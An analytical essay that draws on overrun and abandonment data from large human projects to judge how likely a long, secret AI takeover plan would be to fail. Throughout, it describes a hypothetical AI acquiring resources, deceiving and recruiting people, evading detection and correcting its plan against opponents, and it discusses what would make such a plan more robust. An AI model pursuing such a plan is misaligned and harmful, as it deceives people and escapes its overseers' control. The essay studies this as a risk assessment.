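# What the Failure Rates of Large Human Projects Suggest About the Risk from Long AI Plans

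## Why long plans might fail, and what counts as failure

Large projects such as dams, railways, government computer systems and military campaigns tend to cost more and take longer than the people in charge forecast, and some achieve nothing. This happens even to organisations with plenty of money, experienced staff and strong reasons to succeed. In one database of 16,000 projects, only about 0.5% met all three of their forecasts for cost, time and benefits.

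Some writers on artificial intelligence find this record reassuring. Many accounts of how an AI system might do great harm involve a long plan in which it acquires money and computers, deceives or recruits people, avoids detection, and keeps this up for weeks or months. They argue that if states and companies rarely carry out long plans as intended, an AI would probably fail too.

Adam Elkus made a version of this argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023. Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its result, including false reports, broken machines and, above all, other people with interests of their own. The main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it in secret with a small circle and relied for information on subordinates who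 told him what they thought he wanted to hear. In the AI takeover stories that Elkus criticises, only humans meet friction, although an AI without a body would need people or machines for every physical act. Elkus grants that none of this decisively refutes those stories.

The inference from human projects to AI plans holds only if the causes of failure lie in the world rather than in the planner or the circumstances of human projects. Unexpected rock under a tunnel would delay a machine much as it delays a contractor. But the risk from a change of government depends on how long the project takes. *Project success*, Terry Williams's chapter on public projects, points out that major projects can take many years while elections come every four or five, so a new government with quite different goals may inherit half-finished work. A six-week plan would seldom face that problem.

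The inference also depends on "usually miss their plans" meaning something close to "usually fail", which many people dispute. A project can miss its forecast for cost, dates or benefits and still reach its goal. A railway that opens four years late at twice the price still carries passengers. An AI that planned to steal a file in three weeks would still have the file if the theft took five.

### Four outcomes that people call failure

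An overrun is cost or time beyond the forecast in place when a project was approved. The Sydney Opera House, a famous example, opened in 1973, ten years late and 1,357% over budget, at a final cost of A$102 million, according to *Sydney Opera House*, a case history from the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Few people now argue that it was not worth building, but the overrun did harm. In a conversation with Peter on a University of Sydney podcast, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, called the execution a disaster that destroyed the architect's career.

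A benefit shortfall occurs when a finished project delivers less than its backers promised. Williams gives an extreme example from Norway, where the armed forces built a torpedo battery into the rock of the northern coast, with room for 150 personnel. It opened in 2004 as planned and without a cost overrun, which made it a success by the usual tests of project management. One week later, parliament closed it because permanent torpedo batteries were obsolete.

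Abandonment means ending a project before it achieves its purpose. Austria built the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in four years, but a slim majority voted against starting it up in a referendum in November 1978, and it has never run as a reactor. Japan took far longer to give up on Monju, an experimental reactor. *Why large projects fail*, on the blog Energy Skeptic, puts the spending at $12 billion by 2016, when the government announced that Monju would close for good. Restarting it and running it for ten years would have cost an estimated $6 billion more.

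Construction records contain almost no cases of defeat by an opponent. Rock does not react to a plan to tunnel through it, but an army, a police force or a computer security team looks for the weak point in a plan and acts on it. The difficulty of each step then depends on what the opponent has noticed so far.

These outcomes affect the risk from AI very differently. An overrun in a harmful plan would help its targets only if they used the extra time to notice and respond. A benefit shortfall might be little comfort, because an attack that achieved a tenth of its aim could still be a catastrophe for the people it hit. The reassuring argument depends mostly on plans often being abandoned or defeated before they do the damage.

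Ordinary talk about failed projects is a poor guide to how common they are. Williams cites research by Chipulu and colleagues (2019), who found that people judged a project's success mainly by what it achieved and its failure mainly by how efficiently it ran. Newspaper reports follow the same pattern, so a list of notorious failures will contain many projects that were merely late and expensive.

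Surveys about value show much higher success rates than the 0.5% figure. PMI (2024) asked people whether their last project delivered value worth the effort and expense, and counted 48% as successes, 12% as outright failures and 40% as mixed. PMI (2025) published a later survey of more than 5,800 people, in which half of projects succeeded, 13% failed outright and 37% delivered only part of the expected results. These results are opinions, often from people who worked on the projects, and they cover ordinary projects as well as giant ones. Some of the gap between 0.5% and 50% therefore comes from the sample, but much of it probably comes from how success is defined, because meeting three forecasts at once is a far stricter test than being worth the effort and expense.

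### The arithmetic of a plan with many steps

The argument that long plans are fragile is based on simple math. A conjunctive plan succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose it has n independent steps, each with probability p of success. Independent means that the result of one step does not change the odds for any other. The probability that the whole plan succeeds is then p^n.

If every step of a plan must succeed, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step plan 0.7% of the time. Someone who gets 99 things in 100 right would count as reliable in most jobs, but would almost never complete the longer plan.

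Political scientists applied this arithmetic to government programmes decades ago. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky modelled a US federal programme as a series of approvals and found the chance of getting through all of them so low that it seemed paradoxical for any programme to succeed. Since some programmes do succeed, the model had to be missing something. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) tested the model and concluded that the apparent proof depended on its assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. Estimates of an AI plan's chances can go wrong in the same way. Whoever lists the steps also decides how many to list, so a sceptic can make almost any plan look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a middling chance of success. Real plans also tend to have more than one route to the goal, so some of the listed steps are optional.

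The larger omission is that people can correct faults. At a checkpoint, someone tests the work and redoes any part that is faulty. If a checkpoint follows every step, catches every fault, and allows one retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Each step then succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the plan of 500 steps succeeds 95% of the time.

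With checkpoints, the agent is no more skilled, but it repeats only five steps out of 500 on average. An almost certain failure becomes an overrun of about 1%, plus the time spent testing. This suggests a second way to read the human record. If builders and programmers find and repair their mistakes, their projects will run late but still reach their goals, and some of the overruns will come from those repairs.

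The result is sensitive to how many faults the checkpoints catch. The table gives a plan's chance of success when each try at a step has a 99% chance of succeeding and each caught fault gets one retry.

| Share of faults caught | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 58% |
| All | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

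Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated a related effect with a parable about two watchmakers, summarised in the University of Colorado's notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*. Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Each time the phone rings, Tempus has to start the watch again. Hora puts together stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into the watch, for 111 assemblies in all. When the phone rings, Hora loses only the unfinished unit.

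Simon calculated that, with a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch (quoted on the blog Hapgood, 2016). MIT course notes credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing an error in the calculation. The correct ratio is about 2,000, because Tempus has to place some 2.3 million parts for every finished watch and Hora fewer than 1,200. Both are interrupted at the same rate, so the whole difference comes from how much work each loses when interrupted.

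### What correction depends on

The 95% figure assumes independence, faults that someone can see, and steps that the agent can redo, and real plans often don't meet these conditions. A passage in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), a post about government budgeting, recommends almost the same conditions for organisations, which should make errors "visible and correctable, that is noticeable and reversible".

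Errors that are not independent can make a plan either less or more likely to succeed. If a false belief causes a fault, the retry may fail for the same reason as the original attempt. If that happened half the time, the 500-step plan would succeed about 8% of the time instead of 95%, even with perfect detection. But links between steps can also help. Suppose that half of all agents never err at a certain kind of work and the other half err on 2% of steps. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but half of the agents finish 500 steps without any checkpoints, whereas the simple formula gives 0.7%. The formula also assumes that the chance of failing stays constant throughout a task, but measurements of AI agents on tasks of different lengths cast doubt on this.

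Whether anyone notices a fault depends heavily on the setting. A programmer with good automated tests may learn of a mistake within seconds. According to an account in The New Atlantis, Putin's informants, spies and senior officers all gained by passing on good news, so they sent him false reports that he was unlikely to discover in time. More checkpoints staffed by people with the same incentive would not have helped.

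Some steps allow only one try. If 50 of the 500 steps are like this, and checkpoints work perfectly on the rest, the chance of success drops from 95% to 58%. Secret plans are especially vulnerable, because an agent that has given itself away cannot make its opponent forget. Some construction projects have a milder form of this problem. Energy Skeptic describes projects in which, with each obstacle, the work turns out to be harder and more expensive than anyone expected, and neither small adjustments nor starting over with revised plans makes up for it.

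Engineers call a plan open-loop if the planner fixes it in advance and carries it out without correction, and closed-loop if the planner revises it as results come in. Suppose a driver going to an unfamiliar town memorises every turn and follows the list whatever the road signs show. One missed exit makes all the later turns wrong. A driver who reads the signs can miss the same exit, notice ten minutes later, turn round and arrive late. The p^n formula describes the driver with the memorised list fairly well, but it is much too pessimistic for the driver who reads the signs, unless the road has no way back or somebody has switched the signs.

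Most of the disagreement about long AI plans is therefore about how well an agent could keep using feedback to correct its plan while acting in secret and against resistance. The human cases were chosen for contrast. A large database shows how often plans miss their forecasts, pairs of projects with the same goal show what separates abandoned projects from finished ones, and military operations and seizures of power show what changes when there is an opponent. The AI cases add measurements of success by task length, experiments on how errors build up, and the security incidents of 2026, because these test the same assumptions on AI agents.

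## What a database of 16,000 projects shows

The 0.5% figure comes from a database that Bent Flyvbjerg and a changing group of co-authors, mostly at Oxford and in Copenhagen, have built over more than twenty years. Their first published sample, in 2002, covered 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that the database now has more than 16,000 projects of 23 types, including dams, mines, software systems, defence projects and Olympic Games.

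The team takes its figures from project owners' accounts, auditors' reports, official documents and academic studies, and leaves out interviews, questionnaires and newspaper stories. It has comparable cost data for 11,011 projects in 126 countries. For each project, it divides the actual cost by the estimate in force when the owner made the final decision to invest, adjusting for inflation. Average duration ranges from 1 to 14 years depending on the type of project, so few can have been as short as a six-week plan.

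Outsiders cannot check most of this data. *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024) describes the database as the most extensive of its kind but not freely accessible. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) agree in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that data should ideally be public, but explain that owners often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Information technology (IT) projects supply 5,360 of the 11,011 cost records and roads another 2,086, so an average over the whole database mostly reflects IT and road projects.

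### The headline figures and the "iron law"

Dan Gardner, a journalist who wrote a book about the database with Flyvbjerg, gave the main results in an interview with Mind Tools. A little under half of the projects came in on budget, 8.5% came in on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the promised benefits. In other words, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both, as a review of the book puts it in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

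The 0.5% figure was probably calculated from far fewer than 16,000 projects, because records of benefits are scarce. According to Välilä, the largest sample with published results for both costs and benefits has 1,603 projects, and 0.5% of that would be eight.

Flyvbjerg gave a lower number in an earlier estimate for megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he estimated that about one in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its benefits. He concluded that about one in a thousand does all three. He repeated the estimate in a Cato Institute article to illustrate what he calls the iron law of megaprojects: "over budget, over time, over and over again".

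Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives the right answer only if the three results are independent, which is very unlikely. A late project tends to cost more, because it has to pay its staff and lenders for longer. Three rates of one in ten are compatible with any joint rate from zero to one in ten. Flyvbjerg allowed for error by calculating that rates of two in ten would give eight successes per thousand. The later count of five per thousand falls between his estimates of one and eight, but only by luck, because he had assumed that one in ten projects were on budget and nearly half of those in the wider database were.

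### Overruns by type of project

The overall figures combine project types with very different results. The table gives results for nine of the 23 types, from the 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

| Type of project | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
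| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reports that 61% of solar power projects came in on or below budget, compared with 45% of wind projects, 3% of nuclear power projects and no Olympic Games. Cost overruns at individual Games ranged from 2% for Beijing in 2008 to 720% for Montreal in 1976, according to *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026).

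The Olympics have some of the worst cost overruns of any type of project, but they are among the most reliable at reaching their goal. All the Games counted here took place, and only Tokyo's, during the pandemic, opened in a later year than planned. The opening date is fixed and the host guarantees to pay for any overrun, so problems result almost entirely in higher costs. The count leaves out Denver, which won the 1976 Winter Games but gave them up after Colorado's voters refused to fund them.

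Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the ranking by modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another and only weakly on the parts of other units. Solar cells make a panel, panels make an array and arrays make a farm, so the builders get plenty of practice by repeating a few simple steps thousands of times. A fault in one panel spoils only that panel, which is the same advantage Hora had over Tempus. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production. Nuclear plants are mostly designed for one site, and their costs have generally risen as builders gained experience.

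To test the idea, Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular. The 612 projects of these types had a mean overrun of 12%, against 54% for the other 10,399. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure modularity, and the four types they classed as modular are also the four with the lowest mean overruns, so the modular group was certain to have the lower mean. Roads, which they did not class as modular, had almost exactly the same mean overrun as pipelines.

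The basic mechanism is still plausible, and it would make the structure of an AI's plan more important than its length. Sending the same fraudulent message to a million people is modular work, in which each failure has almost no effect on the whole. Building an unfamiliar weapon is more like building a nuclear plant.

### How a fat tail changes the average

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) describes a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 283 times its estimate. In a group of 100 projects, one overrun of that size would bring the average cost to nearly four times the estimate, even if the other 99 projects finished exactly on budget.

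A distribution has a fat tail when extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. Among IT projects, for example, about 18% run more than 50% over budget, and their average overrun is 447%, according to strategy+business. These projects alone add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the average overrun for all IT projects. That average is only 73% to 80%, depending on the version of the data, so the other 82% of projects, taken together, must have come in on budget or slightly under it. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found much the same in the public sector, where the typical IT project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than expected.

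Statisticians describe the fatness of a tail by a number called alpha. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted their data to a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects above a given cost ratio shrinks by a factor of 2^alpha each time the ratio doubles. Alpha is 2.63 for the modular types and 0.97 for the others, so each doubling leaves about a sixth as many modular projects but about half as many of the others. Because half as many projects at twice the ratio contribute the same amount to the average, each doubling adds about as much as the one before. The fitted curve for these types therefore has no finite mean, and in practice the average tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

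IT probably accounts for much of this result, because it supplies about half of the records and *Regression to the Tail* (2020) gives it an alpha of only 0.9. The same paper gives the Olympics an alpha between 1.2 and 1.7. The Games in its sample cost 2.7 times their original budgets on average, but estimates of the true mean range from 2.7 to 8.5, depending on the curve fitted to the data.

Judging difficulty by the average overrun therefore makes a typical project look harder than it is. The average matters to a government that has to pay for all its projects, but an attacker who can make many attempts and needs only one to work would care much more about the typical case.

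An AI that had to finish before anyone noticed would also care more about delay than about cost, and long delays seem less extreme than large cost overruns. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice as long as forecast, while a fifth cost more than three or four times as much as forecast.

Risk rises slowly with duration. Flyvbjerg reports that each extra year of work on large construction projects is associated with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg put the figure for public-sector IT at 4.2 points. At those rates, the length of a six-month plan would be expected to add only two or three points. This extrapolates well beyond the projects studied, and cost overrun is a poor measure of the chance of failure. Still, these figures give little support to the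 idea that a few months is long enough to make a plan fragile.

### Why the forecasts are too low

An overrun can mean that the work went badly or that the forecast was too low. Flyvbjerg mainly blames the forecast, and there are three competing explanations for why forecasts are too low.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast from one's own picture of how a job will go and ignore how similar jobs went. The remedy is reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg developed into a practical method. The planner picks a group of similar finished projects, looks at how far each one overran, and adds enough to the estimate to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. With the nuclear projects above as the reference class, a planner who would accept a 20% chance of being late should double the planned time. *The Oxford Olympics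 Study 2016* (2016) notes that Kahneman called reference class forecasting the most important single piece of advice for making forecasts more accurate.

An AI might pick up human optimism from its training text, but it could also look up past cases and correct for it. Some of the human bias may come from a wish to impress other people. A comment on LessWrong's *planning fallacy* page quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who made predictions anonymously showed no optimism. This is thin evidence, but an AI planning alone would have nobody to impress. An AI that doubled its time estimates would have fewer overruns, but the work would be just as hard and take just as long.

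Strategic misrepresentation means that promoters deliberately give low figures to win approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) cite interviews by the transport scholar Martin Wachs in which forecasters described repeatedly revising their numbers until their superiors were satisfied. One planner told researchers that planners often know the budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a newspaper column that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

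To the extent that overruns reflect how much promoters lied, they are almost irrelevant to an agent that needs nobody's approval. An AI might well mislead the people whose money or help it wanted, but it would have no reason to believe the false figures itself.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that finished projects can run over budget on average even when forecasts are honest and unbiased, if the forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Suppose a ministry considers 30 railways, each of which would cost $100 million. Honest errors put ten of the estimates at $80 million, ten at $100 million and ten at $120 million, and the ministry builds the ten that look cheapest. Every railway it builds runs 25% over budget, although the 30 estimates were right on average.

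This account applies to AI better than strategic misrepresentation does, because an agent selects among plans even when it needs no approval. If it compares many plans and chooses the one with the best forecast, it will tend to choose one whose difficulties it has underestimated. The effect grows with the number of plans it compares and the size of its forecasting errors. An agent that knew this could lower its forecasts to compensate, but some obstacles would still surprise it.

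The evidence does not show how much each cause contributes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest errors would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, whereas underestimates are far more common. This is a good argument against bad luck as the explanation, but not against selection, which would also produce mostly underestimates among the projects that get built. The planners' admissions show that some promoters lie, but not how much of the average overrun comes from lying.

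### Objections to the database

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a hostile critique of Flyvbjerg's work in 2018. They argued that his sample was unrepresentative, that he inflated overruns by measuring from the budget at the decision to build rather than the later budget at the signing of contracts, and that changes in scope and complexity explained overruns better than bias did. The last point has some merit. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* observes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the project that planners first costed, and some of the extra money may have bought a better building.

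Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the earlier budget is the right one for judging whether decision-makers had good information. They regard changes of scope as a symptom, because planners repeatedly underestimate them. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative but said that actual performance was probably worse, since well-run organisations keep better records and managers with embarrassing results may hide them. That seems reasonable, although notorious projects also attract auditors and researchers, which would bias the sample the other way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also pointed out that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in one of Love's own studies had run over budget. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the dispute in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, attributing the evidence for the planning fallacy to methodological artefacts.

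Estimates from other data vary widely. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found cost overruns in 34% of 542 transport projects, compared with 86% in Flyvbjerg's transport sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that the institute removed 56 projects with very large overruns and assumed no early overruns wherever data were missing. In a set of 51 projects that the institute's researchers compiled themselves, 65% went over budget.

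Välilä's objection matters more for judging harmful plans, because it concerns what a missed forecast implies about a project's results. The database measures benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a railway, and compares that with the forecast. Comparing costs and use with forecasts shows whether a project was more expensive and less popular than expected, but not whether it was worth building.

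Välilä ran simulations to see how often projects with forecast errors this large would still be worth more than they cost. In the sample of 1,603 projects, the average project cost 1.43 times its forecast and delivered 0.83 times the expected first-year benefits. Välilä assumed a working life of 25 years and drew a discount rate between 4% and 10% and an expected first-year benefit between 10% and 50% of the construction cost. The project was worth more than it cost in 87.5% of 1,000 runs. Even with figures for the worst type, bus rapid transit, which delivered 0.42 times its expected benefits, this was true in 51% of runs.

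These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Välilä left out running costs and accepts that the first-year benefits of large infrastructure may well be below 10% of its cost, in which case the average project could easily lose money. But the main point holds, and it applies equally to an attack that cost 43% more than planned and did 83% of the intended damage.

Earlier, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ingenuity. As a result, they start projects they would have avoided had they foreseen the difficulties, and these turn out well. He based this on only 11 projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tested the idea on a much larger sample and found that average benefits fell short of the forecast for every type of project. So ingenuity does not usually make up for the extra cost. It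 may still be enough to get a project finished, but the paper did not test that.

### How many projects get abandoned

The database cannot show how often owners abandon projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues define actual cost as the cost at completion, so an abandoned project has no overrun to record.

Flyvbjerg's description of megaprojects suggests that owners seldom abandon them once work has started. When costs or delays grow too large, owners typically pause the project, reorganise it, find more money and deliver some version of what they first planned. The money already spent makes stopping very difficult. He doesn't give a rate of abandonment. An AI might also be quicker than these owners to give up on a plan that was going badly, or to switch to a better one.

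The best-known abandonment figures are for software, and they are controversial. The Standish Group, an American consultancy, said in its first CHAOS report (1994) that organisations cancelled 31% of their software projects. Another 53% were late, over budget or short of features, and 16% succeeded. *Double Whammy* (2013) calls the report "now infamous" and discusses other research with milder results, including ten studies that found cost overruns of 33–34% and delays of 22%.

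Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef published a more detailed critique in 2010, after applying Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 projects. They found that the definitions of success and partial success mostly measured how well a project matched its forecasts, and counted only errors in one direction. A company could therefore raise its success rate by padding its estimates. The cancellation figure does not have this flaw, but Standish has not released the data outsiders would need to check it.

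Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru found lower rates in surveys of IT departments published in 2008. Respondents reported cancelling about 16% of projects in 2005 and 12% in 2007. The rates of outright failure in the Project Management Institute's surveys were similar, at 12% and 13%. These surveys rely on what people choose to report, but the best estimate for ordinary projects is probably between one in eight and one in six, which makes Standish's figure of nearly one in three a high one.

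Such rates are hard to reconcile with the p^n formula, under which a plan of 500 steps almost never finishes. Most software projects involve far more steps than that, and most get finished, so the people working on them must catch and fix nearly all of their serious mistakes. The failure rate per project also overstates how often a determined organisation ends up with nothing, because a later project may succeed. The FBI, for example, abandoned one computer system for its case files and later completed another.

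## Same goal, one abandoned and one finished: two nuclear plants and two FBI systems

The database of 16,000 projects shows how far finished projects miss their forecasts, but not why some late projects reach their goal and others end with nothing. Two pairs of American projects come close to a controlled comparison. Electricity companies in Georgia and South Carolina hired the same contractors to build the same design of nuclear reactor at about the same time, but only Georgia's reactors ever ran. The FBI tried twice to replace its outdated system for managing case files, and succeeded the second time.

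| Project | Forecast cost | Amount spent | Planned opening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 | $9.8 billion | $9 billion | 2016 and 2019 | Abandoned in July 2017 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $14 billion | $31 billion | 2016 and 2017 | Opened in July 2023 and April 2024 |
| Virtual Case File | $119 million | $170 million | December 2003 | Abandoned in 2005 |
| Sentinel | $425 million | About $450 million | December 2009 | Opened in July 2012 |

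Vogtle's dates and original cost come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), and its final cost comes from an Associated Press calculation in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. The $31 billion excludes $3.7 billion that Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, paid the owners so that it could leave the project. Even without that money, Vogtle cost 121% more than forecast, almost exactly the average overrun for nuclear plants in the database, although the database corrects for inflation and these figures do not. The FBI figures come from audits by the Justice Department's Inspector General.

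### How delay compounded at V.C. Summer

V.C. Summer already had one reactor when its owners, South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, began building two more in 2013. They chose Westinghouse's AP1000, a compact design built largely from big prefabricated sections. By 2015 the work was so far behind that the owners' lawyers hired Bechtel, an engineering company, to investigate. Bechtel's managers spent more than five weeks on site, and its *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) describes in detail how one delay led to the next.

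The contractors started building before they finished the design. Westinghouse announced in April 2015 that its detailed design was complete, but Bechtel found that 15 to 18 months of design work remained and that engineers had not yet released drawings for use in more than 1,000 places. Many of the drawings they had released showed things that nobody could build, so the builders had to request a change each time. Between May and September 2015, Westinghouse's engineers received about 85 requests for every 71 they closed, so the backlog grew.

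The changes also slowed the daily routine. Crews worked from binders of instructions, and in some binders the design changes were twice as thick as the drawings. If anything in a binder had changed in the past 24 hours, the foreman had to wait for an engineer to update it. Crews took about an hour to start work each morning. When somebody left 21 steel bars out of a concrete slab, the engineers made workers drill holes and grout new bars in, which held up the reactor building for weeks. Several people on the project doubted the repair was necessary.

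The prefabricated sections caused a large share of the delay. In May 2014, managers had one lifted into place with as much as half of its assembly work unfinished. Workers then had to finish it without the lifts, lighting and shelter of the assembly building, and were still working on it 17 months later. These sections were modules in a much weaker sense than the solar panels Flyvbjerg and colleagues had in mind. They were complicated and had to fit their surroundings very precisely, and nobody on site had built thousands of them before.

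To catch up, the contractors put many people on a 58-hour week. Bechtel cited studies showing that after about eight weeks of this, people do only about 40 hours' worth of work a week. Roughly a fifth of the craft workers left within the year, and one of the reactor buildings was on its fifth manager. Equipment ordered for the original timetable kept arriving and filled the storage yards, where the weather destroyed its paper labels. The stock records were only 48% accurate, so staff reordered material that might already have been on site.

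By then the site had 1,100 workers in support jobs and only 800 doing construction, and nobody was working in some areas that were ready for work. Construction was advancing by 0.5% a month, while the schedule required 1% a month at that point and 2.5% to 3% later. At 0.5% a month, a tenth of the job takes 20 months, and the owners pay interest and most of the site's running costs throughout.

That time was expensive at Vogtle. ENR's *Construction Delays Stressing Vogtle Project's Economics* reports that when the contractors announced an 18-month delay, Georgia Power and the state's monitors warned that financing costs were seriously straining the project's economics. In *Direct Testimony of Joseph A. Miller Jr. and Michael Skaggs*, the two Georgia Power consultants valued each month saved at $90–100 million, so a year's delay cost more than $1 billion.

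Bechtel had some incentive to give a gloomy account, because it advised the owners to bring in more people with the kind of experience it sells. It also did not verify the information others gave it. But the most damaging numbers came from the records of the contractors, who had no reason to make themselves look worse.

The p^n formula misses this kind of failure because it treats faults as independent. At V.C. Summer, each fault made others more likely by adding to the engineers' backlog, tiring the workforce or putting jobs out of order. The official schedule listed more than 250,000 activities, but it was little help because the planners had fixed some of its dates in advance, which kept the forecast from moving freely when the work did. Bechtel advised them to remove these constraints. Managers reviewed progress every day, but in this respect they were following an open-loop plan.

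Only part of this would apply to a plan lasting a few weeks. Overtime takes about two months to wear people out, and interest, resignations and weather damage take longer to add up. But a growing queue of corrections could overwhelm an AI within days if its mistakes created new problems faster than it could fix them.

### Why Georgia went on and South Carolina stopped

Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy on 29 March 2017. V.C. Summer's owners had earlier reached a settlement with the company that Bechtel called a valuable safety net in case costs kept rising. Westinghouse could not provide that protection once it was bankrupt, so the owners faced the overruns themselves.

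Estimates of how much they had built differ widely. World Nuclear News' *Summer plant construction progress continues* reported that SCE&G put the project at more than 64% complete, while an Associated Press story carried by ConstructConnect described the reactors as one-third complete. The higher figure probably includes design work and purchased equipment as well as construction.

By July 2017 the expected total cost had risen to about $25 billion, with completion in about 2024. Santee Cooper suspended construction because of the delays and overruns, and SCE&G then announced that it would stop too, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*. The two utilities had spent $9 billion. Santee Cooper's share of the debt was $3.6 billion, which its customers are still paying off in their monthly bills, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential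 $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026).

Vogtle's owners faced much the same choice. Staff at the Georgia Public Service Commission, the state regulator, told the commissioners that the reactors were "uneconomic" to complete. They estimated that Georgia Power would receive $5.2 billion for finishing the project while customers paid another $14 billion, according to POWER Magazine's *State PSC Puts Vogtle Future in Georgia Power's Hands*.

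The commissioners voted unanimously to continue anyway, on conditions that cut the company's revenue by $1.7 billion (Georgia CEO, *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Continued Construction of Nuclear Power Plant Vogtle*, 2017). Their chairman, Stan Wise, said the overriding factor was fuel diversity and the plant's long-term benefit (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Georgia PSC approves Vogtle completion*).

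Georgia's owners also had more money. They had the $3.7 billion from Westinghouse, and the federal government eventually guaranteed $12 billion of their loans, which lowered their interest payments. Almost all electricity customers in Georgia share the cost, along with some in Florida and Alabama. In 2023, the regulator let Georgia Power charge its customers for $7.56 billion of the remaining costs, while the company absorbed $2.6 billion.

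Vogtle kept falling behind schedule after the bankruptcy, so good work in that period does not explain why it was finished. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took charge of the site with Bechtel as its builder, and the regulator accepted new opening dates of November 2021 and November 2022 for the two reactors. Four years later, two of the regulator's monitors reported in *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D* (2021) that the first reactor's schedule was still slipping by nearly a month every month.

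They blamed schedules that nobody could achieve. To meet them, managers had concentrated on reaching the big tests and put off other work, so parts often failed the first time and crews had to repair and retest them. The test that brought the reactor's systems up to working temperature and pressure took 93 days instead of 45. The two reactors opened 20 and 17 months after the revised dates. Miller and Skaggs defended the aggressive schedule as a reasonable way to make people work hard, given how much each month was worth.

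Georgia did not clearly make the better choice. According to the calculations WABE cites, Vogtle's electricity will never be cheaper than the alternatives its owners could have chosen. South Carolina's customers got no electricity for their money, but they avoided paying for several more years of construction.

Brookfield, an investment firm that part-owns Westinghouse, may still finish V.C. Summer. It signed a memorandum with Santee Cooper in December 2025. Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion in cash if it goes ahead, and Santee Cooper aims to keep a 25% share, according to the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026). Feasibility work began on site in February 2026. The two sides have since set a deadline of the end of March 2028 for a final decision, and expect an initial cost estimate at the end of 2027.

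The abandoned work has kept some of its value. About 80% to 90% of the hard parts for both reactors were still in stock in 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). Brookfield has chosen a joint venture with The Nuclear Company, a start-up with staff who worked at Vogtle, to manage the construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project*. But the project still needs new licences and a company to run the reactors. The federal regulator terminated the old licences in 2019 at the owners' request. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*, the earlier approval should speed up the new ones.

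### Virtual Case File and Sentinel

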